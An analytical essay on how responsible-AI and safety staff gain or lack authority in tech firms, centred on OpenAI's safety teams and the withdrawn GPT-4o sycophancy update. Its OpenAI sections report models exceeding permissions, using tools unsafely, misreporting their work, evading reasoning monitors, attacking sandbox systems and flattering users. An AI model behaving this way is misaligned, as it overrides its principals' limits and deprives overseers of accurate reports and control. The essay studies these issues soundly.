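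Responsible-AI staff are left with only one of Abbott's three arenas, the workplace, where their employer judges their claims. This is unusual. Doctors and nurses also have to persuade colleagues and managers, but they have the backing of professional bodies and laws. A technology company hires its responsible-AI staff, writes their job descriptions, owns the product they criticise and can abolish their posts. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) draws on Abbott to argue that a company that hires experts and oversees their work keeps jurisdiction for itself, except where an outside professional or legal code limits it. In-house ethicists, unlike company lawyers, have no such code to appeal to.

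### Three sets of interviews

Three interview studies describe this work. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, including four who worked in machine learning and had no ethics duties, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing the field's talks, conferences and webinars. Their interviewees' employers included technology firms and consultancies, and had from about 6,000 to several hundred thousand staff. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies, five that mainly served businesses and three that ran social media platforms.

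These interviews are dated, since the last took place in July 2023, when companies were first hurrying to put generative AI into products. The researchers kept the companies anonymous, so the findings cannot be taken to describe any particular frontier AI developer. The samples are also skewed. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed were mostly ethics staff, so the product managers who overruled them rarely gave their own version.

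### Owning ethics without owning a product

Nearly all the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said their jobs existed because of outside pressure. This pressure followed scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In Abbott's terms, the scandals were a disturbance that opened a vacancy. Companies filled it with people the researchers call "ethics owners". The term comes from the corporate use of "own", where someone who "owns" a project is responsible for it across several departments.

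The ethics owners struggled to say how their companies defined ethics or where it belonged in the hierarchy. Legal, policy, safety, research, content moderation and product design had related duties. Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics came to mean whatever the organisation was not yet doing but could do. Such a jurisdiction is hard to defend because other departments determine its limits.

One of Ahlawat's interviewees had belonged to a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product. The team had to find colleagues who would let it examine their products, and it relied on people with a personal interest in the subject. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director, whom they call Siva, at a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva had never consulted the company's fairness team. He said that each product team had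 its own standards and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring harms than over fixing them. In Abbott's terms, they could often diagnose a problem but seldom decide on its treatment. At one company, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests because people might misuse it. The product team regarded answering them as a selling point. After some argument, it accepted the ethics team's advice on other parts of the system but still let the product answer those requests.

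Ethics staff did not have secure control over diagnosis either. Metcalf and colleagues describe engineers who could dismiss a feared harm because their technical knowledge made them the judges of whether it was realistic. Some ethics staff could not get proper access to products. One told Ahlawat that a product team had not given them a test version that matched what customers would use, so they had to write scripts to collect the product's output from outside.

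Many of these staff did not think they should make the final decision. Several told Ahlawat that their job was to supply good information and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. One complained that product teams compromised ethics to move faster, but still thought the managers should decide. It is therefore too simple to say that these staff lost control of the decision, since some never claimed it.

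### How staff gain influence

Staff who could not give orders relied first on personal relationships. Dave, one of Ali's interviewees, asked around about who had the most influence on a product team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Ayesha, another interviewee, said she had to message engineers often enough to get things done but not so often that they resented it.

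Responsible-AI staff also learned to describe harms in words that product teams already used. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, rarely mentioned fairness or ethics and instead offered to help the team make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff also presented ethical problems as legal risks or public relations crises. The legal argument worked best. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer could override any amount of executive disagreement by saying that regulation required a change. Crises temporarily gave ethics staff unusual freedom to alter a model. One engineer's fix for a period of public tension later grew into a broader project on sensitive content.

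Some teams turned these favours into formal procedures. They built fairness measures into the software that engineers used to compare versions of a product, and added an ethics review to the existing privacy, security and accessibility reviews. At one company the review was optional at first, and staff had to chase people to take part. It later became compulsory with support from senior leaders. Where such procedures existed, named individuals approved each stage of a release, and product teams had to make essential changes before the release went ahead.

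Tedious work also helped staff establish a role. Several of Ahlawat's interviewees compiled inventories of their companies' models, tracing who was responsible for each one and what data it used. Sometimes the original developers had left and nobody understood the whole model. The ethics team used the inventory to identify which systems to investigate.

Abbott expected professions to protect their standing by passing routine tasks to subordinates, but research on experts employed in organisations suggests that this can be a mistake. In *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Ruthanne Huising compared groups of safety specialists in university laboratories. She argued that those who kept doing menial checks won more cooperation from scientists because they spent time in the laboratories and learned how each one worked. Anteby, Chan and DiBenigno's *Three Lenses on Occupations and Professions in Organizations*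 (2016), a review of such research, also covers cooperation between occupations alongside the competition that Abbott stressed. Both amendments to Abbott's theory suit responsible-AI staff, who often gain more from an engineer's cooperation than from a formal right to object.

Like the clergy who borrowed psychiatry's ideas, however, ethics staff who argue from product quality or legal risk can claim only the problems that fit the borrowed terms. A product manager working on fairness told Ahlawat that there was virtually no way to get work done on a problem if it carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product. Another interviewee's team had worked on explaining automated decisions to users until the company moved it to legal compliance, and the wider work suffered.

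Company staff can also help shape the legal standards they apply. Ahlawat and colleagues draw a warning from Waldman's research on privacy professionals. European data protection law allows a company to use personal data for its "legitimate interests" but barely defines them, so people inside companies have had room to do so. Judges may then treat the procedures that companies invented as evidence of compliance.

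### Deadlines and reorganisations

Product teams usually plan between two weeks and three months ahead. An applied scientist told Ahlawat that the product team brought in ethics staff three months before a major launch and said, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Ethics staff who join a project late have fewer treatments to choose from. A model trained on poor data may need better data and retraining, but nobody wants to start that shortly before a launch, so the product team is more likely to add a filter. One company applied a list of blocked terms to all its systems before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Two interviewees who worked on generative AI said their companies had known before release about some of the faults that later dominated the news.

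Ethics staff also had the weakness Abbott saw in work whose results are hard to measure. A product manager can point to more users at the end of a quarter, but an ethics team that prevents a harm has no event to point to. James, an intern in Ali's study, had to show that slowing down a social platform would lose the company less money than leaving it alone, and he never saw evidence that concrete. Engineers who tried software for measuring fairness treated a dispute about what fairness meant as a matter of reaching a pass mark. They asked whether they had to score 80 per cent or 85, and often there was no answer.

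Reorganisations are especially damaging to people whose influence depends on relationships. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects his colleagues had already tried. Each such change, including those that have since affected safety teams at OpenAI, may replace a manager who had agreed to listen with one who has not. Layoffs do more damage. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said that their company had dismissed a senior ethics employee and then informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer. The interviewee did this work unpaid, whereas Abbott's theory would suggest that it would pass to a neighbouring group.

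When the organisation does not support an objection, the person who raises it carries the risk. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to expose it, and he saw nothing that would protect him if he did.

Belonging to an established profession might not have helped him much. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner, which then had a series of fatal accidents. Aircraft engineers have a much older profession than AI ethicists and work under close regulation, but their employer prevailed.

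### Three other grounds for a claim

Employees other than ethics staff also want a say over harm. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for protests, open letters, strikes and lawsuits by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. They catalogued more than 300, of which 25 concerned AI. They define AI workers to include people who design AI systems, supply data to them or take instructions from them. These workers gave three kinds of reason why they should have jurisdiction over how an organisation governs AI.

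Some workers argued from subjection, meaning that the system harmed them directly. Food delivery drivers in China, who held 45 recorded strikes in 2019, showed that their apps sent them along dangerous routes to save time, such as against traffic on one-way streets. Others claimed control over the product of their labour. In 2018, Google employees campaigned against the use of their work in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to improve the targeting of drone strikes.

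A third group claimed proximate knowledge, the understanding of a system that comes from building it or working with it every day. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan illustrate this with a letter from 1986, long before the period they studied. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose members included fourteen employees of the telephone company AT&T and thirty outside computer scientists, told President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would be too unreliable to run, because programs of that size always contain errors and nobody could test this one fully.

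The workers' grounds mostly do not carry over from one case to the next, as the abstract knowledge in Abbott's theory does. A driver has excellent evidence about one delivery app but no special competence to judge a recruitment tool. Engineers who object to the use of their own code have a moral claim that weakens when the company uses somebody else's. Proximate knowledge is the closest of these grounds to abstract knowledge, but it resembles the craft knowledge of the ward attendant at Manteno. The 1986 letter is a better example of abstraction. Most of the scientists listed worked outside AT&T, and their argument about testing would have applied to any program of similar size and complexity.

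Rivals can also claim jurisdiction on these grounds. Product teams told ethics staff that they knew their own systems best and should settle the ethical questions themselves, and Ahlawat and colleagues report that some went ahead without consulting anyone. If the people closest to a system get to judge it, they will usually be the engineers who built it rather than a central ethics team.

Management normally makes the decision, whichever ground workers choose for their claims. After months of protest over Maven, Google published AI principles, which its managers then interpreted. Management also decides when workers base their claims on abstract knowledge. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute that began after she submitted a research paper for management's review. The paper criticised a type of language model central to Google's search business,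 and people close to the case alleged censorship.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's sample consists of disputes reported in the press, mostly in English, and more than half of the wider archive comes from seven American companies. The sample shows how workers argue once persuasion inside the company has failed, but not how often such persuasion works.

### After 2023

Later research suggests that responsible-AI work has become more routine but has not gained much influence within companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. The early studies describe individual enthusiasts who tested products for bias on their own initiative, sometimes after an informal chat at work. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs,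 routine tests and required documentation, which is now part of some employees' performance targets. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often do not prioritise this work over other AI development.

The review also contains signs of workplace assimilation. Data scientists and product managers now use fairness software and checklists themselves, though they do not always understand these tools. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn and others in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure the software offered without knowing what the measures meant. Ordinarily, this gap would leave specialists with control of the theory. But more than 120 papers found that even people assigned to responsible AI often lacked the necessary expertise, so their claim to abstract knowledge was also weak.

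*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve the templates and checklists of one technology organisation. Drawing on observations of meetings and interviews with two governance staff and three data scientists, it concluded that the forms were a lesser problem than practitioners' disconnection from the process and resistance to it. The title illustrates that resistance. In Abbott's terms, a colleague who says this is rejecting the diagnosis before anyone has discussed the treatment. The study is small, but it describes the same attitude that Siva had expressed a few years earlier.

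Job data suggest that employers now want different responsible-technology skills. Deb Donig has tracked this job market for four years as a research fellow of All Tech Is Human, a network for people in the field. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, she reports that ethics-focused roles fell from 58 per cent of these jobs in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while technical roles concerned with compliance and regulation reached 66 per cent. She adds that much of the remaining ethics work is temporary and advisory.

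Donig's figures cannot establish her conclusion that the field has "largely evaporated". They are shares, not counts, so the number of ethics roles would not have fallen if the total number of jobs had grown a little more than sevenfold. She does not give her sample size or explain how she sorted the jobs, and her ethics category also includes algorithmic auditors and diversity specialists. Still, a move from ethics to compliance would fit what Ahlawat's interviewees saw in 2023. It is also compatible with the new specialised jobs in Deng's review, many of which are for software engineers, data scientists and policy analysts. Ethicists' work may continue under engineers' job titles, but engineers would then be likely to define it.

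British practitioners have begun to describe themselves as a profession in the making. In April 2025 the trade association techUK published a paper on this, prepared with a working group of about 40 members. Buckley (2025) summarises the paper for techUK in *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession, A Field in Formation* and identifies three gaps: unclear roles and places in the organisation, no structured career path and no standard training. Practitioners come from philosophy, law, compliance, computer science and business, and some compare the field to privacy work twenty years ago.

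Many of Buckley's proposals here repeat the list of traits that Abbott rejected, and a programme of certificates and courses looks much like the escalator model of professionalization. A certificate would not oblige a product manager to listen to the person who holds it. Her other proposals come closer to addressing that problem. She wants companies to give these staff enough authority to influence development and direct access to senior leaders, but only the companies can grant that. She also asks professional bodies to separate ethics from auditing and compliance. This could backfire, because if lawyers take compliance and outside firms take auditing, the ethicists will have to explain what work remains for them.

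### Jurisdiction or assignment

Most of the responsible-AI staff in the interviews had an assignment, which their employer could give to someone else, rather than a jurisdiction, which colleagues would respect even when it was inconvenient. Product managers chose when to involve them and which recommendations to follow, and executives could end the arrangement at will.

The best evidence that ethics staff have won jurisdiction comes from companies with compulsory reviews. Product teams there expected the review and thought about possible harms in advance, which suggests that they had accepted the staff's claim. But executives had made the reviews compulsory and could reverse that decision, and product teams often had the final say on what to change. When ethics staff won disputes by citing regulation, they relied on the lawyers' authority. Ethics staff therefore hold what Abbott calls an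 advisory settlement, with somewhat firmer control over measurement in a few companies.

Interviewees mostly described compromises and late fixes, not releases they had stopped, as Abbott's theory predicts for staff without public or legal support. This confirms the theory less strongly than it seems to. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, and employees who stopped a launch may well have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

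## OpenAI's safety teams, from Superalignment to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, in a rare public example of a stopped launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had decided the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

In the three years before the decision, OpenAI created, closed and rearranged several teams for AI risk work. Their history is a test of whether any of them held a jurisdiction and whether, as Abbott's theory predicts, neighbouring groups took over a closed team's work.

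### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could lead to human extinction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who already led alignment research at the company.

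Leike's earlier team had trained models with human feedback, built models that helped people evaluate other models, and tried to get AI systems to do alignment research. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports him saying that most of its members had joined the new team. The new problem was more abstract. People cannot reliably grade the work of a system that understands it better than they do, so the researchers needed methods that would still work when human judgement failed. One plan was to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods caught the worst faults.

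This was a strong claim in Abbott's sense because it defined a problem that a product engineer could not easily describe as an ordinary bug, and because the group making it already had a research programme. The company backed the claim by publicly promising 20 per cent of the computing power, or compute, it had secured so far, over the four years. Alignment researchers need compute to train and test models, and they compete with other teams for the same scarce chips.

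The promise was less definite than it sounded. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and it expected many teams to contribute to that work. In an AXRP podcast interview that month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike first said the compute was for "this effort" and then broadened the phrase to alignment. The promise also covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it might acquire later. If its compute had then quadrupled, the promised share would have fallen from 20 to 5 per cent of the total.

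### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the launch, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike explained in public posts that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) quotes his best-known complaint, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

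Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never allocated it the promised compute. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI could have answered that more than three years of the period remained and that the wording allowed it to count alignment work by other teams. But the same wording left the team with no way to insist on receiving a fifth of the compute. The team had won its claim in public but failed to get the chips in the workplace, even though the chief scientist was one of its heads.

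Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into its other research groups and made John Schulman, another co-founder, the scientific lead for alignment. Altman had publicly accepted much of Leike's diagnosis, but management kept the choice of treatment and did not restore the team.

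### Where the work went

Some of the expertise left the company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research, and Schulman followed in August 2024. That part of the work moved to a rival firm but stayed within the same occupation, rather than passing to a neighbouring occupation.

Two more OpenAI teams also ended. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, when its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment but does not show that it took over any of Superalignment's research, and a similar name is weak evidence that it did.

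Safety Systems, a group whose work was closer to the company's products, lasted longer. Johannes Heidecke became its head in 2024. He worked on model alignment, reward systems that score a model's answers against rules, and tests for dangerous abilities. He too left in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

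Chen argued that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This addresses a weakness of responsible-AI staff, who often joined projects too late to change much. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Both could be right, because a researcher who is present from the start can influence many small choices about training but may find it harder to oppose the launch of a model that her own managers have spent a year building.

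The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team that month. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides largely agree about the new arrangement. Separate leaders are responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, and all of them report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. In the original article, Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture, though Jain may have it if she oversees every subject.

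These changes partly fit Abbott's account of vacancies. The tests for particular dangers survived because a cybersecurity researcher or a biologist can describe such a test in the terms of their own field. Within about two weeks of the reported disbanding, OpenAI was making its most serious assessment yet of a model's ability to attack computer systems. Superalignment's long-range question is harder to trace. OpenAI still does alignment research, but in its statements of August and September 2026 it mostly described this work as a safeguard for the models it was then training, and it did not mention the goal of solving the problem of superintelligence by mid-2027.

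Abbott's theory fits these changes imperfectly, because moving work between teams does not necessarily move it between professions. Most of the people involved were machine-learning researchers before and after each change, so the same kind of expert may still have been defining the problem. The clearest evidence of a change in profession would be a group with different training taking on the work, and information security specialists are the obvious candidate.

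### Astra as a security problem

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents took unauthorised actions against the systems of outside organisations. The company was still dealing with the consequences when it began assessing GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sets out the company's capability thresholds. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached no higher than High, the level below Critical.

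OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the previous night, from expert assessments and several days of internal tests, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. In Abbott's terms, it began treatment before it had finished the diagnosis. Because uncertainty was enough to justify action, the safety staff did not have to prove the danger first.

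They had more evidence by 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a series of tests, each addressing a doubt about the one before. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because a public test's answers may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a program that runs the code on web pages. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke out of the restrictions in both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

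The company still released Astra that month. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a model that refused more requests. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra and Sol into giving forbidden help with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and Sol refused 59 per cent.

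Restricting access is a familiar treatment in information security, where specialists have long decided who may use dangerous tools and under what conditions. It is also commercially convenient, since OpenAI could classify Astra at its highest level of danger and still sell it in the same month. On 5 November it did much the same with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only vetted customers could use the model, and that OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The diagnosis behind this treatment is that whether the ability is dangerous or valuable depends on who uses it.

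### The pauses

A list of approved customers does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged this by distinguishing harm from malicious people using the model from harm caused by the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The second kind can happen during training, before there are any customers.

On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

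During these pauses, security and alignment staff worked on the same problem. Security staff isolated programs from one another and from the internet. Alignment researchers changed the rewards so that models would be less likely to cheat or hide what they had done. Monitoring overlapped with both kinds of work, since it involves checking a model's written reasoning for bad intentions and then interrupting the model as a security guard would.

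OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitored. The company had promised Superalignment the same percentage, but the two figures are not comparable, since the promise was a share of all the compute the company had secured in 2023 and the estimate is an overhead on certain tasks. Safety work did still get substantial compute in 2026, for a task with alerts and response times that a security department would recognise, whereas the researchers of 2023 had been asking for compute to investigate a question that might have no answer for years.

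Under the new monitoring, the most serious alerts go immediately to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is the nearest thing in OpenAI's public statements to authority over treatment, because the teams do not have to persuade an executive first. But the authority is narrow, and the safety team shares it with the researchers whose work a pause would interrupt.

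On 20 September a research model in training went beyond its permitted limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That looks slow against the 30-minute rule, although the alert may not have been in the most serious category. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after strengthening its defences and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

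### GPT-6.1 as an alignment problem

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during this second pause, but for a separate reason. The September incident involved a different model, while GPT-6.1's faults had appeared in internal tests of how it behaved when working for a user.

Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so. Jain said it was also more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always accurately report what it had and had not done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that there is "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

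Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains the trade-off in making GPT-6.1 less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. If a lazy model is asked to update a company's accounts and finds that it lacks access to one file, it gives up, whereas a persistent model may look for another way in. A product manager could reasonably call this progress, while an alignment researcher would see a model that ignores the limits of its permission. In Abbott's terms, the behaviour is the objective side of the problem, and the dispute is over what to call it.

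The alignment diagnosis led to a different treatment from the one for GPT-6. Vetting customers would have helped little, because a model that misreports its work would mislead honest customers too. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 and said it would investigate what had gone wrong and continue to refine the model. The diagnosis did not strictly require this, since the company could have offered the model only for closely supervised tasks or relied on the monitoring it had built for GPT-6, which can stop a model mid-task. Its decision to do neither suggests that someone with authority thought security measures should not have to contain this fault. OpenAI had taken the same position on 1 September, when it said that monitoring could not replace good alignment as models became more capable.

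People outside OpenAI also make this kind of diagnosis. The company called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test with decoys that gave models very hard or impossible security tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The tests differed, so both results may be correct. They show that whether a model counts as "aligned" depends a good deal on who chooses the test, which is less true of whether it can break into a browser.

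### Who had the final say

In the press accounts, OpenAI's safety team found the faults in GPT-6.1, the team's head explained them, and "OpenAI" decided not to release the model. The company's formal rules place that decision above the safety team. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with that group and that a committee of the board oversees them. The word "may" leaves open whether the group must review every case.

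Formally, this is an advisory settlement, the same kind that most responsible-AI staff had. But practice can differ from the formal rules, as Abbott knew from Manteno, where the attendant had often decided what the doctor would sign. If OpenAI's executives now sign whatever Jain's team recommends, the team has authority over treatment even though the framework gives it only an advisory role.

Several facts support that reading. The model was due within weeks, and OpenAI was in an intense rivalry with Anthropic. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when having nothing to show was awkward. The head of safety systems, rather than a product executive, explained the decision to the press. In August the company had also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, while much other research waited.

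A more cautious reading is that executives adopted the safety team's diagnosis because delay had become prudent. By late September OpenAI had already stopped training its best models after the incident of the 20th, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace. In July, The Next Web had reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company, which had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Releasing a model in those weeks that was known to exceed its permissions would have been reckless on commercial grounds alone. Withholding it also cost fairly little, since GPT-6 Astra had only just gone on sale and GPT-6.1 was an update to it. Paying customers would also have noticed the faults, so Jain's team, like the responsible-AI staff who argued from product quality, could point to a plainly defective product.

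The cautious reading explains more of the evidence, especially the timing of the decision. Safety staff had worried about deceptive models since at least 2023, but OpenAI's public pauses and its one publicly shelved model all came within about three months of the summer's incidents. The two readings are partly compatible, because professions in Abbott's history often gained jurisdiction after a disturbance, and an emergency arrangement can become a habit that colleagues take for granted. A better test would be a release that safety staff stopped in a year without such incidents, over a product team's recorded objections. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone objected to shelving GPT-6.1, or what Jain's team recommended. The public also doesn't know how many models the company has released against its safety staff's advice.

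Later events suggest that management kept control of the standard. On 17 November, nearly two months after dropping GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time, and that Anthropic's stock market debut was days away. The blogger thezvi quotes the system card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning.

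Incomplete reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The company may well have reduced it to a tolerable level, and it deserves some credit for disclosing what remained. But the press accounts give no scores for GPT-6.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has a published definition that critics can hold the company to. The accounts of the decision give no such definition of Jain's "bar" for staying within scope and reporting honestly, which makes it easier for the company to relax that standard later.

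The people who apply the standard are no more secure. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Since 2023 OpenAI has changed the head, the reporting line or the name of nearly every team that might have claimed jurisdiction over its models' risks. Jain's team had more visible influence in September 2026 than Leike's had in May 2024, but that influence was not much more secure.

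## ChatGPT's flattery and mental-health problems: testers, product metrics and clinicians

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding faults in internal tests. It had received a weaker warning about an earlier model in April 2025, when some of its testers felt that a ChatGPT update was slightly off, although the measurements looked good. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

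Families later sued OpenAI over the deaths of people who had confided in ChatGPT, and the company recruited doctors and psychologists to help decide how ChatGPT should answer users in distress. Many of these clinicians had a licence and public standing, while responsible-AI staff had no licence and little standing. The clinicians' work at OpenAI therefore gives some idea of how much influence a profession's outside authority gives its members inside an AI developer.

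### The April update

That spring about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how staff prepare an update. They train a candidate model on good answers and then use reinforcement learning, scoring its answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

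OpenAI believes that this signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls this pattern sycophancy and says that a model may exploit quirks in the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. By OpenAI's account, the updated ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. If a user wrote that he had stopped sleeping because he was close to a great discovery, such a model might congratulate him on his dedication.

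OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before the launch. The results of the automated tests generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, though they included questions about suicide and health. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it.

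In the remaining check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers talk to each candidate model at length. Some of them said the update "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on those impressions alone. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

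The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This explained the fault in training but not why nobody had stopped the launch. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer post of 2 May and compared it to a good engineering report on an outage, except that a personality had broken. OpenAI disclosed the testers' unease only in the longer post.

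### Two ways to recognise a fault

The testers and the staff who ran the trial had collected different facts about the same model. Abbott called this fact-collecting step colligation. A tester compared a long conversation to her experience of earlier models and to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for model behavior. The staff added up ratings, preferences and patterns of use across many people, most of whom would not have known how the model talked to someone else in a crisis.

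The testers noticed the behaviour but classified it as a matter of tone, and complaints about tone belong to product design. Product staff had a good answer: users liked the tone. That answer would have been much weaker if the testers had called the same behaviour a danger to people with delusions.

The testers could examine the new model but had no name for its fault, although a better category existed inside the company. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying how models mirror users and encourage emotional reliance. But this research was not yet part of the release process, and the researchers had no role in the review.

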